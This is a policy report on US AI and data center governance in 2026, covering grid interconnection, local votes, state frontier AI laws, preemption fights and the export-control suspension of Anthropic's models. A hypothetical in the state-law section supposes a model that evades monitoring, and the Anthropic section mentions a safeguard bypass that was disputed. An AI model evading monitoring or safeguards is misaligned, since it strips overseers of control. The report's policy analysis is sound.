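PJM's proposal deserves the most attention because its region includes Northern Virginia and much of Ohio. The grid operator now takes about two years to study a new power plant or arrange service for a large customer. Under its Fast Energization plan, it would study both together in one year and require money and proof of readiness earlier to screen out speculative projects. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) reports that PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The new process would start in late 2027, and the first projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026).

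Some of the customers the process is meant to help doubt that it will work. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that combining everyone in a "mega queue" will slow both new power plants and customer connections. Neither side's claim can be tested until the process runs. Even if PJM is right, shorter studies won't speed up the construction of lines. A customer facing the seven-year wait that CSIS describes would still wait six years if the study took one year less. PJM concedes that the speed of studies is the part of the problem its planners can influence.

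On October 9, 2026, FERC also rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal that would have let PJM cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state powers and might be discriminatory. Data centers avoided the harsh rule on power cuts but also lost an interim service that the plan would have offered. PJM has since proposed requiring data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances instead of switching to their generators.

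The most advanced changes are in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. FERC has approved its process for deciding on large connections within 90 days, though that is a design target and no record of actual decision times has been published yet. In June 2026 FERC also approved a service that lets a data center connect while the operator is still building the lines it needs, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The customer can use this service for up to seven years, but its power supply isn't guaranteed. This eases a binding rule, at least for companies that can shift their computing elsewhere when power is short.

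### Voters and local governments

Many communities tried to stop data center construction while the federal government was trying to speed it up. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments.

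The 40 defeats were not all equally serious. The breakdown by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, shows that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in their favor. Nine of the 40 were advisory, so they bind nobody. The rest included:

- five complete bans and twelve partial ones;
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide one;
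- four rezonings that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused;
- two requirements for a public vote on big projects.

Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), so the results are weaker evidence about the other nine states. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which is less than a quarter of what any data center that meets the definition in Trump's order uses. The order gives federal agencies no power to override these votes. Even the legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would leave zoning to the states.

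Local officials had already been restricting data centers without a public vote. Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that at least 20 Ohio municipalities, including Dayton, have passed moratoriums, and that the builder of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village of Lordstown, which passed a ban and then a moratorium after the company had applied under the old zoning. Lawmakers in 14 states introduced moratorium bills in 2026, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had generally supported data centers, signed an order with new rules for approving them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

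State policy may become even stricter. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, and *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that many of the winners' platforms included hard-line positions on data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, campaigned on an immediate moratorium, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Texas legislators may not agree to a moratorium, but a company choosing a site this winter still has to consider the risk.

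Companies may still find places to build. Powhatan County's board was unanimous, and opponents had already organized in most of the communities that held votes. But in a Gallup survey described in The McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026), about 71% of American adults opposed a data center in their area, so companies can expect opposition in many of the places they try next.

### The environmental objection

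Opponents of data centers worry about water, electricity, noise and land use. The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100-megawatt data center can use about 530,000 gallons of water a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. That would supply nearly 1,800 homes, at 300 gallons a day for a typical household. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote at 500,000 gallons, just below that estimate.

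They object to the federal changes because a NEPA review makes an agency find out about such effects, and usually publish them, before it commits itself. Executive Order 14318 told agencies to create new exclusions on "any sufficient basis," which leaves a lot to each agency's judgment. The presumption about loans could also let the government finance nearly half of a data center without studying its effect on the local river.

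Supporters can answer that NEPA requires a study but doesn't forbid anything. Pollution limits come from the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which no president can waive by order. An exclusion is supposed to cover only actions that normally have no significant effect, and the order steers projects toward polluted land that has few other uses. Data centers also bring investment and property taxes, which some towns badly want.

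This reply is convincing about small projects, such as a building added to an existing campus. It is weaker for a new site with its own gas plant, because Trump told EPA to loosen the regulations under those same pollution laws. Federal review also could not have settled the complaint about electricity prices, which may have moved the most voters. PJM blames rising prices on a shortage of new power plants, and says that large customers such as data centers are the only major source of growth in demand. Its plan would show states what each data center costs the grid, and state regulators would decide whether to bill the company for it.

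## Has federal policy removed state AI laws?

Federal policy had not ended any of the main state AI laws by early December 2026. The Senate voted down a national ban on such laws in July 2025. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, argue that federal law overrides them and withhold grants. A year later, the order had led to a proposed policy statement, a delay in broadband funding and court filings in support of one company. States kept passing AI laws, and large developers now have public reporting duties that they didn't have under Biden.

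### What states require of frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

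Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can use the law to block a model's release.

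Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days after Trump's order. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows many of California's requirements, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers, a payments industry publication.

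Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that no other state law had required such audits. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own policies, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), so a developer with weak policies could still pass. Legislators of both parties supported the bill almost unanimously.

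Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue discovers on February 1, 2027 that one of its models has evaded monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. It would probably have to report this to New York by February 4 and to California by February 16. The California report would take little extra work, but wherever the developer was based, it would have to investigate fast enough to meet New York's deadline.

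These duties are broader than the confidential Commerce survey that Trump ended, and they come with publication and fines.

### What states require of deployers

Colorado passed the best-known law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to disclose, report and prevent bias. The legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, then rewrote it in May 2026, so the original version never took effect.

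The current version focuses on companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring, and the Associated Press groups it with transparency laws. It drops the original's broad duties to prevent discriminatory results. But the FTC says the law could still make AI companies liable when customers' use of their products results in discrimination, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

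Texas took a narrower approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material. A difference in outcomes between groups isn't enough to prove intent, so an employer whose hiring software rejects more women than men has broken this law only if it meant to discriminate, although federal employment law may still apply. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and can then seek up to $12,000 for one the company could have fixed or up to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

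Legislators have lately been more interested in chatbots. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed laws in 2026 on how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Connecticut's law bars a companion chatbot, meaning one that keeps up a relationship with its user, from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed it not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage its use.

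### The moratorium that the Senate struck

Congress tried to stop state AI laws before Trump did. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate supporters made the ban a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet.

They also tried to exempt laws on children's online safety (Bullock, 2025). The compromise failed, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed that December, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

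### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties supreme over state law. A president's instruction to his own officials does not override state law unless it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him. The Supreme Court applied this limit in Medellín v. Texas (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to carry out an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, and the justices held that his memorandum did not bind Texas.

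Executive Order 14365 doesn't claim to preempt anything, as Bullock points out. It directs officials to take steps that might lead to preemption later or make states reluctant to legislate. These are its main instructions and their results.

| Instruction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Justice Department to sue over unlawful state AI laws | It joined one suit against Colorado and backed another against Minnesota |
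| Commerce to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026 | Apparently not published |
| Commerce to withhold some broadband money from listed states | Guidance delayed for every state, and no known loss of money over an AI law |
| Agencies to consider withholding other grants | No known loss of money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard | No standard adopted |
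| FTC to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | Statement proposed in July 2026, apparently not final |
| Advisers to recommend a law to Congress | Published on March 20, 2026, not enacted |

Trump justified the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), by arguing that differing state laws make compliance harder, particularly for startups. He also argued that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate activity in other states.

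The argument about startups applies much better to deployment laws than to the frontier laws. Most of the duties in California's law, and all those described above in New York's, apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Even the lighter duties California puts on smaller developers begin at 10^26 training operations, which cost about $139 million in the earlier example.

A leaked draft of the order criticized California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. The signed version dropped both passages and named only Colorado's law. Bullock thought the change made a challenge to SB 53 a little less likely but still probable. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over the California law.

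### The government's arguments in court

The order suggests that the Justice Department challenge state AI laws under the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from the clause that a state may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a principle called the dormant commerce clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a version of this argument in September 2025.

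The argument relies on Pike v. Bruce Church, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court said that a law with only incidental effects on trade is invalid if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. But in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross in 2023, the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which are raised in other states. The majority emphasized whether a law deliberately favors in-state businesses.

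Bullock thinks the main state AI laws would probably survive because they treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. To strike down New York's law, a judge would also have to find its safety benefits negligible, though the legislature thought otherwise. Bullock may be slightly too confident, since six justices in Ross wrote that courts can still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. But he is probably right about the outcome, because courts have long left safety to the states.

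xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over the original discrimination law, and on April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. Its lead argument was that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not the commerce clause. The law would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, which the department says compels them to discriminate. The department also objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

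If the complaint about unintentional differences is right that a state can't require companies to avoid them, federal employment law is in doubt too, because it also makes employers liable for disparate impact. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this problem in 2009, and the Supreme Court has never resolved it. The complaint about the diversity exemption is easier to make, because the Court has become much stricter about policies that favor a group by race, and a state can delete the exemption and keep the rest of its law.

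No court has decided these questions in the Colorado case. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed not to ask for an injunction until the state attorney general finished writing regulations. In return, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on that request. This relief was temporary and applied only to xAI. The legislature then rewrote the law.

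It isn't clear whether the intervention came from the new task force. The Justice Department did not answer that question for Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication that it had carried out its threat to challenge a state's AI law in court, but that report seems to overlook the Colorado case.

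xAI's other case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before it took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

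The judge refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch. He did not discuss whether the law is constitutional, but he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

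The Justice Department's opposition to Minnesota's law on sexualized fake images was odd. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and such images harm both. But the order's exception for child safety covers only the recommendations to Congress, as Bullock had warned, so the Justice Department is still free to oppose such laws.

### Has any state lost money?

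The threat to withhold broadband money looked like the order's most powerful tool. Bullock thought it could discourage states more than the lawsuits could. He cited two conservative writers who argued that small, rural states need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it.

The threat covers the BEAD money that states don't need for building networks, about $21 billion. States had planned to spend it on other things, but in June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, withdrew its approval. NTIA was due to explain by March 11, 2026 how states could use the money and which states might be ineligible. It postponed the guidance five days before the deadline because it had received so many comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment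 Funding* (2026).

The delay has continued. On June 30, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, promised a House subcommittee guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency decided to spend some of the money on homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said further guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting for guidance on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

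All of this affects states equally whether or not they have AI laws, so it doesn't punish states for regulating AI. Commerce also can't apply the condition as written until it publishes the list of burdensome laws. California, which has more AI laws than most states, accepted its BEAD funding in November 2026. Its dispute with the White House over the terms concerned net neutrality and a rule that makes phone companies serve everyone in their area (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

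The uncertainty may still influence legislators, because a state that passes a strict AI law in 2027 can't know whether the law will cost the state money. This effect would be hard to detect, since there is no record of bills that legislators decide not to write.

### The two commissions

A regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, so Trump asked two independent commissions to look for that power. One of them, the FCC, regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. In September 2025, before the order, it had asked about preempting state AI laws as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building broadband networks. California's attorney general and 23 others objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups argued that Congress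 never gave the FCC authority over state AI laws.

That objection is strong, because almost every business runs on communications networks, as AI models do, and a power to regulate everything that uses the internet would be enormous. FCC chairman Brendan Carr told lawmakers that he would open the proceeding Trump had asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop, but he appears to have gone no further.

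The FTC has been more active. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their products' answers toward ideological goals. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceiving consumers.
2. AI companies lead users to expect accurate answers, so a company that distorts answers for an undisclosed purpose deceives them.
3. A state law that requires such distortion conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

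The commission's main example is Colorado. A developer that fears liability for discriminatory results might adjust its model's answers, for instance to make approval rates for two groups of applicants more equal. The FTC argues that if users don't know about the adjustment, the developer has deceived them, and that complying with Colorado law is no defense.

The weakness in this argument is that the FTC also accepts disclosure as a cure for deception. A developer can comply with Colorado's law without deceiving customers if it clearly tells them how it adjusts results, so the state and federal laws need not conflict. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC could instead use a looser test, under which a state law is invalid if it obstructs a federal law's purpose. But even that argument is difficult, because Colorado doesn't forbid companies from disclosing their adjustments. Judges also don't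 have to accept a policy statement, because it is only guidance.

The proposal could hurt the companies it is supposed to help. A business could face an FTC investigation if it adjusts its hiring software to comply with Colorado law, or enforcement by Colorado's attorney general if it doesn't. Arnold & Porter warns that the risk extends to companies that only customize or use someone else's model. They would have to decide how prominently to disclose the adjustment, since the FTC suggests that a line in the terms of service won't be enough.

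### Have states changed course?

Colorado is the only state that rewrote a law the order criticized. The timing suggests that federal pressure contributed, since the Justice Department joined xAI's suit in April and the legislature acted in May. But legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the order, and Governor Jared Polis had asked them for changes when he signed it in 2024, so they would quite possibly have narrowed it anyway. The administration still objected to the new version, which the FTC used as the main example in its July proposal.

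Elsewhere, states have continued to pass AI laws. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState in S&P Global. This is lower than the counts given earlier, probably because trackers define an AI law differently. Legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. CCIA's annual survey, published on December 1, 2026, found that state AI regulation was still expanding and attracting interest from both parties (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

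Legislators have narrowed their aims, though. Governors vetoed or weakened several of the broadest bills, including some that would have made developers responsible for bias, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. New laws more often cover one use or a few very large companies. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all Republican states with large rural areas, passed chatbot laws in the first six months after the order. The White House had promised to leave child protection alone, so these laws don't clearly show whether the funding threat deters states.

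### Lawsuits under general consumer law

States can act against AI companies without AI-specific laws. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had sued in June. The complaints include claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

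Private groups can use some of these laws too. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws on unfair business practices. They asked the court to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to the insurance publication Claims Journal. A judge is unlikely to order anything so broad. The attorneys general have a more conventional case because they allege misleading statements about a product, which consumer law is meant to address.

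The executive order is unlikely to block these suits. Preempting AI-specific laws would leave general ones in place, and the White House said it would not target state laws against fraud. Developers could therefore still be liable under state law even if the federal government won against Colorado or California. That liability could also far exceed a $1 million fine under SB 53, as Anthropic's copyright settlement showed.

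### Should there be one national standard?

The best argument for a national standard is that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so it can't follow 50 different rules about how to train it. The strictest legislature therefore sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote for its members. In a letter reported by S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy make this complaint about New York, calling it a "de facto national regulator."

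The risks are national too. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, federal agencies would have most of the relevant expertise and intelligence, rather than California's emergency services office. Small companies that use AI complain instead that they must check each state's rules before selling there, though estimates of the cost vary enormously.

States reply that the federal government proposes to remove their laws without replacing them. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and the White House accord that companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state legislators have been a "backstop" on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. The state frontier laws are also similar enough that complying with a second one costs little. California lets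 its emergency services office accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict.

The argument for uniform rules is convincing for training AI models but much less so for using them. Employment, insurance and consumer protection laws have always differed by state, and a company that already follows 50 sets of employment rules can adjust its hiring software too. For training, it matters most that federal duties are in place before state laws are preempted. Preempting the state frontier laws now would leave large developers with no general duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. A federal law with similar duties would give companies one rule with little loss of protection for the public.

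### What Congress might pass

The White House's March 2026 recommendations would stop states from regulating AI development, from punishing developers for what other people do with a model, and from unduly burdening uses of AI that would be legal without it. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. Congress would create no new AI regulator. Developers would thus lose their state duties without taking on comparable federal ones.

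Members of Congress who want to preempt state laws have mostly offered something in exchange. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would also write some existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on use or deployment. Trahan's office explained which laws would go, according to Roll Call:

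- California's A.B. 2013, on disclosing training data, would be preempted.
- Part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content, would be preempted.
- The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal version.

The federal version would give large developers a uniform rule, with requirements similar to California's but heavier penalties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, defined with nearly the same figures as in California. Penalties could reach $1 million per day, so a developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53.

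Colorado's law and the chatbot laws should survive under this draft, because they concern how AI is used. But the line between use and development isn't always clear. Connecticut requires companies to program companion chatbots in a certain way, and a company could argue that this regulates development. Safety groups said the preemption would reach further in practice than its sponsors claim. The Associated Press reported "withering criticism" of the draft from important members of both parties.

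The Senate draft reported in September would place more requirements on developers, including a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Developers could go to federal court if the government blocked a release. Stan identifies the negotiators as Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published any text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

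Neither draft moved quickly. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that progress would be slow. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a modest one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

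Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so negotiators will have to start again with different committee chairs. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare), Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill that only preempts state laws has little chance in the new Congress, since such a bill could not win 51 votes in a Republican Senate in 2025. Trump can veto a bill he thinks regulates too much, so a deal would probably have to combine preemption with federal duties on the largest developers, as both 2026 drafts do.

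## What new federal constraints have appeared?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most capable AI models off the market for 18 days. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to a model. In the same month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model from the public. The government has since added a classified review of powerful models and a safety accord with six companies, and the FTC has demanded documents from developers. The government acted almost entirely through letters to individual companies, requests and contract terms rather than rulemaking, so developers can't always look up what it expects of them.

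### June 2: a voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a White House ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory to make the program.

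The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
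4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave partners two weeks of exclusive access, the public would get the model after about six weeks.

Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no right that a company can enforce against the government in court. The order disclaims mandatory licensing only in the section on the review. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

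In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) call the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far. The White House denied on social media that it was overseeing models.

### June 12: the letter to Anthropic

In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5, the company's public model, or Mythos 5, a more capable version for cybersecurity work. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened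 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's export bureau, BIS, sends privately to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

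Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026).

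### June 26: OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

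OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26. It presented the limit as a short-term step and said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default," according to Fortune (2026).

The executive order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses such a request. But OpenAI received this one while Anthropic's two best models were offline, so it knew what the government could do. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain why OpenAI cooperated, because it had reportedly been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut its models down.

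After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the limited release. The dates come from Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

### June 30: Commerce withdraws the controls

Commerce relaxed the Anthropic controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press, and he exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, in a message quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return on July 1.

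In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, work with officials on standards for later releases, and report malicious use to them, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Spencer Fane adds that Anthropic promised the government access to its frontier models before release and set aside computing power for joint research. These promises go further than the voluntary review in the June 2 order, which lets a developer decide model by model whether to take part.

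### Where the accounts conflict

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk in the letter that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get the models. The public argument was mostly about Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around them, and that this weakness could help someone operate a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

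Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

They also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. The House members asked Commerce when it had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic time to respond.

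The public evidence on this weakness favors Anthropic, although some of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. CAISI later agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong," but Anthropic had improved them by then, so CAISI's judgment doesn't show how strong they were on June 12.

The government's wider concern about the models is easier to defend. The Wilson Center cites people involved in the discussions who said Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon." The law firm Mayer Brown also thinks the public record gives some support to the finding of a military intelligence risk, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

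In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Kessler said CAISI, not BIS, assesses models. He acknowledged that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that license applications get, but said it didn't have to.

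Officials have also described their role in releases inconsistently. When OpenAI got what a source called a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. A week earlier, Lutnick had said the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was accurate for Anthropic, which had needed a license. OpenAI didn't need one, but it still waited until the government finished testing.

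### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a license when an item could end up with military intelligence users in a few named countries. Lutnick used these provisions to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreigner, including those with no connection to military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used them this way before.

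A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the export rules, the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's answers don't fit this definition well. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

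Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by training its own on a huge number of the first model's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But distillation is also a slow form of reverse engineering, so the treatment of object code suggests that the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make every conversation a release.

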